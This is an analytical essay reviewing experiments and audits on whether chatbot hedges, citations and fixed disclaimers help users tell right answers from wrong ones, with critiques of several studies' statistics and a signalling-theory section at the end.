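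The phrases also differed little from one another in the confidence behind them. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared consistent because it had the smallest errors both within and across sets of questions, but the confidence levels behind its phrases were also as close together as any model's. A model whose phrases all mean roughly the same thing is easy to predict but tells readers little, like the chatbot that always displays "70%".

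Most models kept their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and much of the similarity came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When they left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between the orders (1 would mean an identical order) fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. One small model's correlation stayed the same.

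These results concern models that were instructed to hedge when uncertain. They compare the models' wording with their confidence, which is different from accuracy. A model that repeats the same mistake in every answer counts as fully confident, so even wording that matched its confidence perfectly would not warn a reader of the mistake.

### What people could learn from a model's confidence

A model's internal confidence can be a better guide to its errors than the text it shows. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information readers miss. They recruited 301 people and used three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o). Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers took the model's confidence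 from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see.

The team compared people with the models in two ways. One was the calibration gap, which is the difference between their calibration errors. To calculate each error, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence, found the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged those differences. People's errors were much larger than the models', on multiple-choice questions mainly because people expected too many answers to be right. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people's error was about 29 percentage points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

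The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and models tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' usual explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, so most of the information in the models' confidence did not reach them. The researchers chose questions that spread evenly over the models' confidence levels, so the gap might be different for an ordinary mix of questions.

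In a second experiment, responses began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each version came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and the expression of confidence. People believed responses more when the wording was more confident, which is reasonable if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be correct.

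Longer explanations reassured participants without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants believed them more, but their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

The team then reanalyzed their existing data to see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgments in which a participant happened to see low-confidence wording on a low-confidence answer, medium on medium or high on high. Both gaps narrowed in this subset, although people's calibration error generally stayed above the models'. The result shows that people could use well-placed hedges if models supplied them.

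Recognising a doubtful answer didn't help people find a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of their choices agreed with the model's. Their accuracy did not improve when the wording matched the model's confidence. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. People who doubt an answer would need another source to find a better one. The experiment gave participants only the model's response and their own knowledge, whereas the patient with pancreatic cancer could ask a doctor.

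### Whether hedges improve decisions

For *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", in half of the answers. Another saw impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", in half of them. A third group saw the answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI.

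First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and people who saw them gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from less reliance on the system's wrong answers, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better, because the difference between a significant and a nonsignificant result can itself be due to chance.

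The improvement is surprising, because the researchers had placed hedges on right and wrong answers alike. A hedge therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and could not help people who had no other way to check the answer. If hedges had only made people distrust the system, people would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones, and their accuracy would have stayed the same. Most likely, the hedges sent people to the linked pages or other sources, where they could find out which answers were wrong.

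The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows that the placement of hedges matters a lot. Among moves that already had precise descriptions, adding hedges to all the incorrect moves, and only those, cut their acceptance from 59% to 34%.

The impressive result came from hedges that depended on knowing the right answer in advance. No chatbot can place its hedges that accurately, so the researchers also tested hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. The AI hedged 42 moves, of which 29 were wrong. Acceptance of those wrong moves fell by 15.8 percentage points, but acceptance of right moves fell by 18.4. Neither change was significant, and people were about as good at telling right moves from wrong ones as they were without hedges. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

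### What people infer from a missing hedge

Marking some items as doubtful can make the unmarked ones more believable. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed this with news headlines. People who see warnings on some false headlines may assume that fact-checkers have approved the rest, even when nobody has checked them.

In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. It also raised the perceived accuracy of headlines without it, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. This increase was statistically reliable but tiny, about a third the size of the label's effect on the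 headlines that carried it.

The second experiment put a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When stamps were used, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped false headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. Afterwards, 38.3% of these people said they thought unstamped headlines had been checked and verified.

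This inference is reasonable. In the first experiment, half of all the headlines were true, compared with two-thirds of those without a warning. Pennycook and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that a rational reader should believe unmarked headlines more if some checking has taken place. The harm comes from unmarked false headlines, which gain credibility along with the true ones. Belief can also rise by more than the missing warning justifies. In Sadi and colleagues' data, the lack of a hedge should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of an error by only about four percentage points.

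Nobody appears to have tested the implied truth effect directly on AI answers. A test could compare how often people accept the same unhedged answers when other answers have hedges and when none do. The 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues had groups that would allow this comparison. The puzzle experiment showed no sign of the effect, since people did not accept right moves more often when all the wrong ones had hedges. But that study was small and used a different task, and a fact-checker's verdict may affect people differently from an AI's own expression of doubt.

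If the effect does carry over, rare hedges could do more harm than good. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings increase average belief in false headlines when fewer than a third of those headlines have a warning. Based on the average effects in their first experiment, the threshold is closer to a quarter. Sadi and colleagues' models hedged on about a quarter of their wrong answers. The comparison is loose, because the size of the effect probably depends on how many items people think somebody has checked.

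Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. When three-quarters of the true headlines also carried a "TRUE" stamp, people no longer favoured unstamped headlines. They would share 26.9% of the unstamped false ones, slightly fewer than when there were no stamps, and only 16.0% thought that unstamped headlines had been verified. A chatbot could similarly mark each answer as checked, doubtful or unchecked, so that a missing hedge would no longer look like approval. Answers marked "checked" would need to have actually been checked, or the label would reassure people just as a missing hedge does.

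## Citations that are seen but not checked

A citation lets readers check a claim by opening the source. It also shows them that the claim can be checked, which can reassure them even if nobody opens the source, much as a label saying "checked" would.

Footnotes in a scholarly book are some evidence that it is reliable, even for a reader who never looks them up. Thousands of people may see the same footnote, and a single suspicious reader could expose an author who invented one. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person. If the woman with pancreatic cancer doesn't open the link to the hospital's nutrition page, probably nobody will. If the chatbot attaches links to right and wrong answers equally often, she can't judge from their presence whether this answer is right.

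### Higher ratings for answers with citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust, including citations that had nothing to do with the answer. Each of 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They saw no citations, one or five. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants had to hold the mouse over a number to see the web address. Some got addresses that a Google search had returned for the answer, which the researchers call valid citations. Others got random addresses from earlier participants' questions. Even the valid citations weren't the chatbot's sources, because the search took place after it had answered.

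Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not significant. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with valid ones, after adjusting for participants' age, politics and other characteristics.

Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). A check was counted whenever the mouse passed over a citation number, so some checks may have been accidental, and participants may not have read the cited pages. People gave lower ratings to answers they had checked. The researchers explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people check when they already have doubts. Seeing the source's address could also have lowered the rating.

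According to the abstract, citations increased trust "even when the citations were random", but the paper's only direct test of random citations against none doesn't show this. The test includes answers with random citations only if a participant checked them. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). The test therefore leaves out the random citations that nobody looked at, which could have raised trust just by being there. If people check citations when they doubt an answer, the test also compares answers they already doubted with uncited answers that they may or may not have doubted.

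The paper's regression allows an indirect comparison between random citations and none. Having citations added 0.394 points and having random ones subtracted 0.268, so random citations scored 0.126 points higher than no citations. Given how much the ratings varied, the margin of error on this difference is at least ±0.2, and probably wider because the analysis treats ten ratings by the same person as independent. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that citations raised trust on average, but not that random ones did.

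The lower score for random citations is puzzling too, because they looked the same as valid ones until someone checked. If people checked about one answer in ten, checking could explain the average gap of 0.27 points only if the gap on checked answers was about 2.7 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so those with valid citations would have had to average about 10, the top of the scale. Participants also didn't become less trusting on later questions after checking a random citation. Some of the gap may be a chance difference between the groups.

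### What happened when people opened the links

The trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues measured both whether people accepted answers and how they rated them. Each participant saw eight answers, four of which had three links each. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity and led to mostly accurate pages.

Links alone cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points. When people had both links and an explanation, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they had neither, though they also accepted right answers most often (79.9%). The explanation may have made them feel less need to check the links. People opened links on 22.1% of wrong answers with an explanation and 27.9% without one, but the effect of explanations on clicking was not quite significant (p = 0.086).

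Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on all four answers that had them. Overall, participants opened links on 318 of 1,232 answers (25.8%). The table combines answers with and without explanations, and the d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links shown | 72.7% | 80.5% | −0.26 |
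| Links shown, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −0.03 |
| Links shown, at least one opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.57 |

People told right answers from wrong ones much better when they opened a link. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that difference may come from the kind of person who does. Even after opening a link, they accepted 63% of wrong answers, although the pages were mostly accurate. Evidently, people often opened a page but either didn't find the relevant sentence or didn't believe it over the chatbot.

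Links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about eight percentage points overall. If everyone would otherwise have accepted 80.5% of them, a little over half of the fall came from answers whose links people opened, and the rest came from answers whose links they didn't open. People could see the full web addresses without clicking, which may have made some of them reconsider, but the fall for answers with unopened links could also be chance.

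How often people click depends heavily on the setting. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud in front of a researcher, and the click rate was 63.8%. The researchers note that this setup can change how people behave. In the team's 2024 experiment on hedges, participants rarely clicked source links. If those hedges helped people by making them check, most of the checking probably happened outside those links.

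### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In the trivia experiment, links without an explanation raised people's rating of how well a wrong response justified itself from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale, but fewer people accepted those responses. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, as Ding and colleagues did, links on wrong answers would have seemed only to reassure people. Links raised the ratings more for right responses (from 2.58 to 4.45), so the ratings did carry some information. Ding and colleagues didn't record whether the chatbot's answers were right, so their experiment can't show whether the extra trust was warranted.

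The quality of the sources also matters. A reader who opens an accurate page about the question may find the mistake, but a random link won't help her. Kim and colleagues tested only good sources, and they warn that junk or broken links could do harm by making a response look more trustworthy. If so, a bad citation would work like a placebo explanation.

Payment is a less likely reason. Ding and colleagues paid everyone $2 and Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75, so neither group of participants had an obvious financial reason to be right. But the trivia participants had to commit to an answer that could be wrong, while Ding and colleagues' participants only had to move a slider. Having to answer may be enough to make some people look at the evidence. A patient deciding what to eat has a far stronger reason to check, and neither experiment shows how much difference that makes.

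Neither experiment tested a wrong answer that cites a real page which is on the right subject but doesn't support the answer. A reader who glances at such a page may become more confident in the wrong answer.

### How often the source supports the claim

The best-known citation failures involve sources that don't exist. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fictitious legal authorities generated by an AI system. Readers can quickly discover that a source is invented by looking it up, but it takes longer to discover that a real source doesn't support the claim, because they have to search the page for support that may not be there.

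Researchers noticed this second problem early. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people evaluate popular AI search engines and found, according to Kim and colleagues, that the responses often contained inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Later audits suggest that the problem has persisted even as systems have got better at finding pages. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit from Salesforce AI Research, covers AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which read many web pages and write a report. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

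*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. The team, from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, had 14 models write research reports and tested each citation in three ways. Software checked whether the link worked, and an AI judge decided whether the page matched the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim's facts. Four of the models show the pattern.

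| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Judging by these figures, a quick look at a source is a poor way to check a claim. With GPT-5.4, 52.3% of cited claims lacked support from their source. If every supporting page was on topic, a reader who opens the link and sees that the page is about the right subject can lower that chance only to 49.1%. For the cancer patient, a hospital page headed "Diet and pancreatic cancer" would be almost no evidence that the advice about fat came from it.

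When Onweller and colleagues let two models use their search tools more times, the models' citations got worse. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of claims with support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, at least 92% of links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. The reports based on more searching could therefore mislead users, who would naturally take a long report with many sources as a sign of thorough work.

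The support figures may be too low. The team's software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. The topic judge saw at most 5,000 characters of each page, and if the same limit applied to the support test, the judge would have missed evidence further down. A claim also failed if the judge was uncertain. The paper calls this measure factual accuracy, but a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't mention it. The models ran in the team's own research software, so the companies' products may do better or worse, and newer models have come out.

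In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran 1,000 of the users' prompts on models directly. Only 1% to 2% of citations had invented web addresses. The citation next to a claim supported it in roughly 30% to 46% of cases. Some other claims were supported by a different citation in the same response, so a reader who opened only the nearest link would not have found the support. On three of the platforms, 14% to 53% of claims rested on pages that the system had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the system had found.

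Claims without any support were also the least reliable. An AI judge scored claims for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5, and ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the adjacent citation supported them and 2.84 when they had no support. A reader who confirms that the source supports a claim therefore has some evidence that the claim is true, though the judge was imprecise. When Amani and colleagues compared its ratings of whole responses with human ratings, the two were within one point of each other only 67% to 77% of the time.

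These audits use different systems, questions and definitions of support, so their percentages can't be averaged or read as a trend. All of them found that a working link to a relevant page often fails to support the claim beside it. The links in Kim and colleagues' study supported the claims beside them more often, so the study's results probably show what citations can do at their best. Interfaces that link each claim to the passage behind it could make these failures easier to spot.

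### Checking in ordinary conversations

Most chatbot answers don't draw on a web search. In Amani and colleagues' data, ChatGPT searched the web in 6.1% of exchanges, although the share was rising. An answer can still sound as if it has sources, because a phrase such as "research shows" suggests that evidence exists without giving the reader a source to open.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, searched two large collections of real conversations for wording that appealed to research, experts or another outside authority. Users had shared one collection publicly and had agreed to give the other to researchers. Among 368,644 answers that made a checkable claim and received a relevant reply, 31.9% contained such wording but only 1.33% contained a web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. A hand check of about 20 flagged answers found that the software had flagged about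 two-thirds of them correctly, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw on screen, so the true gap could be even smaller.

In 28.7% of cases, the user's next message either asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. That is much higher than the rate at which Ding and colleagues' participants checked citations, but asking a chatbot whether it is sure is different from checking a source, because the reply comes from the same system that made the claim. The records don't show whether anyone clicked a link or looked elsewhere, and they exclude the last answer in a conversation if the user never replied. The patient might read the advice about fat, close the window, and then phone her doctor or change her diet, and the data would include neither. No public study appears to have counted how often people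 open a chatbot's citations in everyday use.

Averages also hide how unevenly people question answers. Biswas and Lin looked at 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant replies. In the most sceptical tenth, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when the user wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). Someone who follows technical advice and finds that their computer still doesn't work knows something is wrong, whereas the cancer patient may get no such sign.

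Answers with web addresses drew more questions and more objections than answers without them, even after adjustment for platform, topic and answer length. If links mainly stopped people from asking, answers with links should have drawn fewer questions. But the links may not have caused the doubt, since a user who is already arguing with a chatbot is more likely to demand a source and get one.

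## Warnings and disclaimers that never vary

The line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." appears under both good and bad answers, so it gives readers no evidence about whether a particular answer is right. It can still correct their opinion of the chatbot as a whole if they thought it was never wrong.

### Correcting an opinion of the whole system

A reader who learns that she has overrated a chatbot should accept fewer of its answers, but a warning that is the same on every answer doesn't help her choose which ones to reject. Her threshold for accepting an answer (c) rises, but her ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d′) doesn't change.

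Suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and its users accept 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. If a warning raises c by 0.3 and leaves d′ unchanged, users accept 91% of the right answers and 77% of the wrong ones. They avoid about 8 errors and lose about 35 good answers, so the extra caution is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for advice about cancer, but it isn't for help with a crossword.

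The warning "can make mistakes" corrects readers' trust only crudely, because it is equally true of a system that errs once in 10,000 answers and one that errs half the time. If every chatbot carries the same warning, readers can't use it to choose between them, and anyone who already knows that chatbots make mistakes learns nothing from it. A warning such as "wrong on about one medical question in ten" would also stay the same from answer to answer, but it could correct readers who trust the system too little as well as those who trust it too much.

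A constant warning could also raise d′ if it made people check, as the evenly spread hedges in Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment probably did.

### Tests with law-school questions, bean jars and diagnoses

The most encouraging result for a constant disclaimer comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers asked 400 people to answer two hard questions from the law-school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had arranged to be good or bad. One group saw only the advice; for another, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the whole context.

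The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, "followed" means the person moved more than halfway towards the advice, and advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved the estimate. d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

| | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school questions, plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
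| Law-school questions, with disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Bean jars, plain advice | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Bean jars, with disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

With the jars, people who saw the disclaimer followed less advice of both kinds and were no better at telling the two apart, as expected from a correction to the whole system. On the law-school questions, d′ more than doubled. One possible reason is that people can find the flaw in an argument by rereading it, but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. However, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who didn't, which suggests that it didn't make them check more carefully.

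Chance may be a better explanation. On the law-school questions, people followed right advice more often (p = 0.2) and wrong advice less often (p = 0.05), but neither change was clearly significant alone. The ratio between the two rates did change significantly (p = 0.04). The team made twelve such comparisons for the disclaimer across both tasks, and two were significant. The disclaimer did not significantly change the accuracy of people's final answers.

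Bo and colleagues also tried two other ways of making people think. One group saw the advice with its uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and another got an argument that supported an answer without stating it. On the law-school questions, both groups rejected significantly more wrong advice than the group with plain advice, but they seemed to follow less of the right advice. Oddly, highlighting did no better than a fixed sentence, even though it varied from one answer to the next. It marked words the model had given a low probability, but a word in a correct answer can have a low probability because the answer could be phrased in other ways. Participants knew that red meant "uncertain" but not how the team had measured uncertainty.

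Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning in ChatGPT's own wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. The students then received feedback supporting the diagnosis they hadn't chosen, which they believed came from ChatGPT, either with the warning prominently displayed or without it. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

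The title claims too much. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. Kıyak and colleagues point out that the students gave the advice about half the weight that people in earlier experiments did, which left little overconfidence for the warning to correct. They also wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so switching was neither right nor wrong, and the trial can't show whether the warning helped anyone spot bad advice.

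In both experiments, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. People may not do this in ordinary use, so there might be more overconfidence for a warning to correct. But users who haven't thought about the question may also be less inclined to stop and read the warning.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on whether people notice false output from chatbots and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they examined. In one experiment they reviewed, information about the source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-written misinformation influenced them as much as before.

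### Warnings that fade into the background

People stop noticing things that never change. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and suspect that their disclaimer would lose its effect over time. Their participants saw it four times in about ten minutes, and Kıyak and colleagues' students judged only three cases. A regular user may see the same line hundreds of times in a month, so results from first encounters probably make it look more effective than it would be in regular use.

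Ignoring a warning that never varies is partly sensible. Someone who has read it under 50 good answers has correctly learned that it doesn't predict errors, and she doesn't need to reread it to remember that chatbots can be wrong. But she loses the reminder when she is about to act on an answer, and that may be the most useful thing a constant warning offers. To measure this loss, researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks and compare how they treat wrong answers at the beginning and the end. None of the experiments described here did this.

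The evidence for Todkar's claim of "banner blindness" to AI disclaimers is very thin. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.11 for texts about AI with a banner at the top and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer. Since respondents reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, their ratings can't show whether they overlooked the banner.

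### Caution mistaken for honesty

Readers may also take a warning as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. One of Todkar's respondents did, but the study's ratings don't establish this effect.

Research on people gives somewhat better reason to expect the effect. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites evidence that investors find managers more credible, at least in the short term, after the managers disclose bad news about future earnings. Cain suggests that a patient whose doctor admits to receiving research money from a drug's manufacturer may conclude, perhaps correctly, that the doctor is unusually open or must know a great deal about the drug. But managers choose to disclose bad news, while a chatbot's fixed disclaimer involves no such choice at the time of the answer.

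In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning than "can make mistakes". They showed 418 people in the UK an AI system that assessed photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. One group first learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the system's assessment a lot. Participants then saw 15 assessments and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100.

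Trust averaged about 73 in the group that had seen this weakness and 67 in a group that had seen no examples of the system's work, a significant difference. This doesn't prove that showing people the flaw raised their trust, because the first group had also seen two ordinary examples, one where the system was confident and one where it wasn't. The fair comparison is with people who saw only those two examples. Their trust averaged about 71, which was not significantly different from 73.

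So the demonstration did not clearly raise or lower trust, although participants' answers to the check questions suggest that they had noticed it. According to the abstract, disclosing limitations reliably affected how well trust matched the system's performance. But the team compared trust with six measures of performance, and the group that had seen the flaw differed significantly from the group without examples on only three of those comparisons. In all five groups, average trust was not significantly different from the accuracy of the assessments that people had seen, so disclosure may have had little to correct. Because the analysis uses average trust, it also doesn't show whether the demonstration helped people trust wrong assessments less than right ones, and Ventura and colleagues never told them which assessments were wrong.

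### Who has to do the checking

The warning "Check important info" makes users responsible for catching errors, whether or not they can. A programmer can check a chatbot's code by running it, but a patient who asked for diet advice would need a dietitian to check the answer. If she could easily reach one, she might not have asked a chatbot.

Such a line may also be there to protect the company, but Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Professionals can't shift the responsibility to a chatbot either, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* discovered. In both cases, the party that passed the information on had a duty to check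 it. A patient who uses the advice only for herself has no such duty to anyone, and she bears the harm if it is wrong.

### Freer advice after a warning

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can also make the advice itself worse. They studied conflicts of interest, where an adviser gains from misleading someone. In their experiment, one person guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for an accurate guess, while another, whose interests could differ, advised her. They compared what happened when the guesser knew about the adviser's conflict of interest with what happened when she didn't.

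Disclosure made the advice more biased. According to Cain and colleagues, advisers exaggerated more partly because they expected recipients to discount the advice and wanted to offset that, and partly because they felt morally free to exaggerate after giving fair warning. Recipients didn't discount the advice enough.

An invented example shows how disclosure can leave a person worse off. A jar holds $15, and an adviser gains if the listener guesses high. If he doesn't disclose this, he suggests $19 and she guesses $19. If he does, she takes $3 off whatever he suggests, but he suggests $24, so she guesses $21. She was right to be suspicious, but her guess is $6 too high instead of $4. Disclosure does harm whenever the adviser's extra exaggeration is greater than the listener's extra discount.

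Cain gives several reasons why listeners discount too little. They assume that a conflict of interest makes people lie, when much of the bias is unconscious. Patients accept that drug-company money influences doctors but rarely believe that it influences their own doctor. People also find it hard to disregard a number once they have heard it. In one study, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe (451). Higher numbers led to later guesses, although everyone could see that the numbers were irrelevant. A chatbot's wrong answer could similarly influence a reader who has just read that it may be wrong.

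Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. The objection is reasonable, but it comes from one of the researchers who found the harmful effects. Some other researchers think that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce those effects outside the laboratory.

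Evidence from medicine is also mixed. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions for several classes of drug, while a 2012 federal law hardly changed drug companies' average payment to doctors but led the companies to pay more to fewer doctors. Where state laws required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. These laws put payments on public record, which is different from an adviser warning someone in person.

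The coin-jar experiments are only weak evidence about chatbots. A listener can infer the likely direction of bias from a disclosed conflict of interest, but not from "can make mistakes". The coin advisers also chose each suggestion knowing that the other person had received a warning, whereas a developer doesn't write each answer. The nearest equivalent would be a company that tests a health feature less thoroughly because a disclaimer will appear beside it. That is plausible, but none of these experiments provides evidence that it happens.

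### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots have been giving fewer medical disclaimers. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a 2025 analysis, not yet peer reviewed at the time, that tested models released between 2022 and 2025 by OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. Only 1% of the outputs from 2025 contained a disclaimer. The analysis counted a disclaimer only if the output said the system wasn't qualified to give medical guidance. Advice to see a doctor was not enough. This definition may matter a lot, because Denecke and Gabarron cite other recent studies in which 70% to 100% of chatbot responses included disclaimers about health advice.

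The decline in disclaimers deprived readers of a useful signal if models had attached them more often to answers that were likely to be wrong. If nearly every medical answer had one, the disclaimers didn't help readers tell good advice from bad. We can't tell which was the case by counting disclaimers unless we also know which answers were wrong.

The old disclaimers may have helped newcomers correct their opinion of the whole system. They were also more specific than "can make mistakes", since a reader might not realise that a fluent medical answer comes from something with no medical standing. But there is little evidence that they protected anyone. Denecke and Gabarron's survey included chatbot answers with and without disclaimers, but the comparison is badly confounded because only one of the seven answers with disclaimers was wrong, compared with four of the eight without. Depending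 on the scenario, between 50% and 89% of people said they would seek a second opinion after advice with a disclaimer, and between 41% and 88% after advice without one.

Very rare disclaimers could be worse than none because of the implied truth effect, in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign that something is accurate. However, few people may see enough disclaimers for this to matter.

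Users probably lose little when a fixed disclaimer disappears. The patient with pancreatic cancer would be little worse off without "I am not a doctor" beneath the advice about fat. She would lose much more if the chatbot also stopped telling her to ask her medical team before changing her diet, because the team can find the mistake.

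## Why developers and models produce reassuring disclosures

Many disclosures, such as a disclaimer under a system's answers, are as easy for a developer to add to a bad system as to a good one. Economists have long studied when people should believe such statements. Their theories mostly concern people or companies who want something from the reader, but training can also teach a language model to reassure people without anyone intending it.

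### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing, as when a friend who wants you at her party tells you the address. But a developer who earns money from every customer has a reason to call an unreliable system reliable.

Suppose 30 of 100 AI systems are reliable and buyers can't tell which. If all 100 developers call their systems reliable, a buyer who hears the claim should still put the chance that it's true at 30%. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that unverifiable claims, or "cheap talk," can convey some information when the speaker's and listener's interests only partly diverge, but that the claims become vaguer as those interests move further apart. A developer who wants to keep its customers might therefore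 be honest about which tasks suit its system but exaggerate how well the system does them.

In his 1970s work on job markets, Michael Spence showed that employers could learn something about applicants from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people found it harder to complete. In general, a signal is credible when it is harder for an unreliable sender to produce than for a reliable one.

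Suppose a developer gains $5,000 by convincing a customer that its system is reliable, and the customer will ask 1,000 questions. The developer could offer to pay $100 for every wrong answer. If the system errs 1% of the time, the guarantee costs $1,000 and is worth offering. At a 20% error rate it costs $20,000, so a developer who knows its system is that unreliable won't offer it. A $3,000 report wouldn't help the customer tell the two developers apart, because both would profit from publishing one. A certificate that costs everyone the same has a similar problem and may even attract weak applicants.

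### Why silence doesn't always look bad

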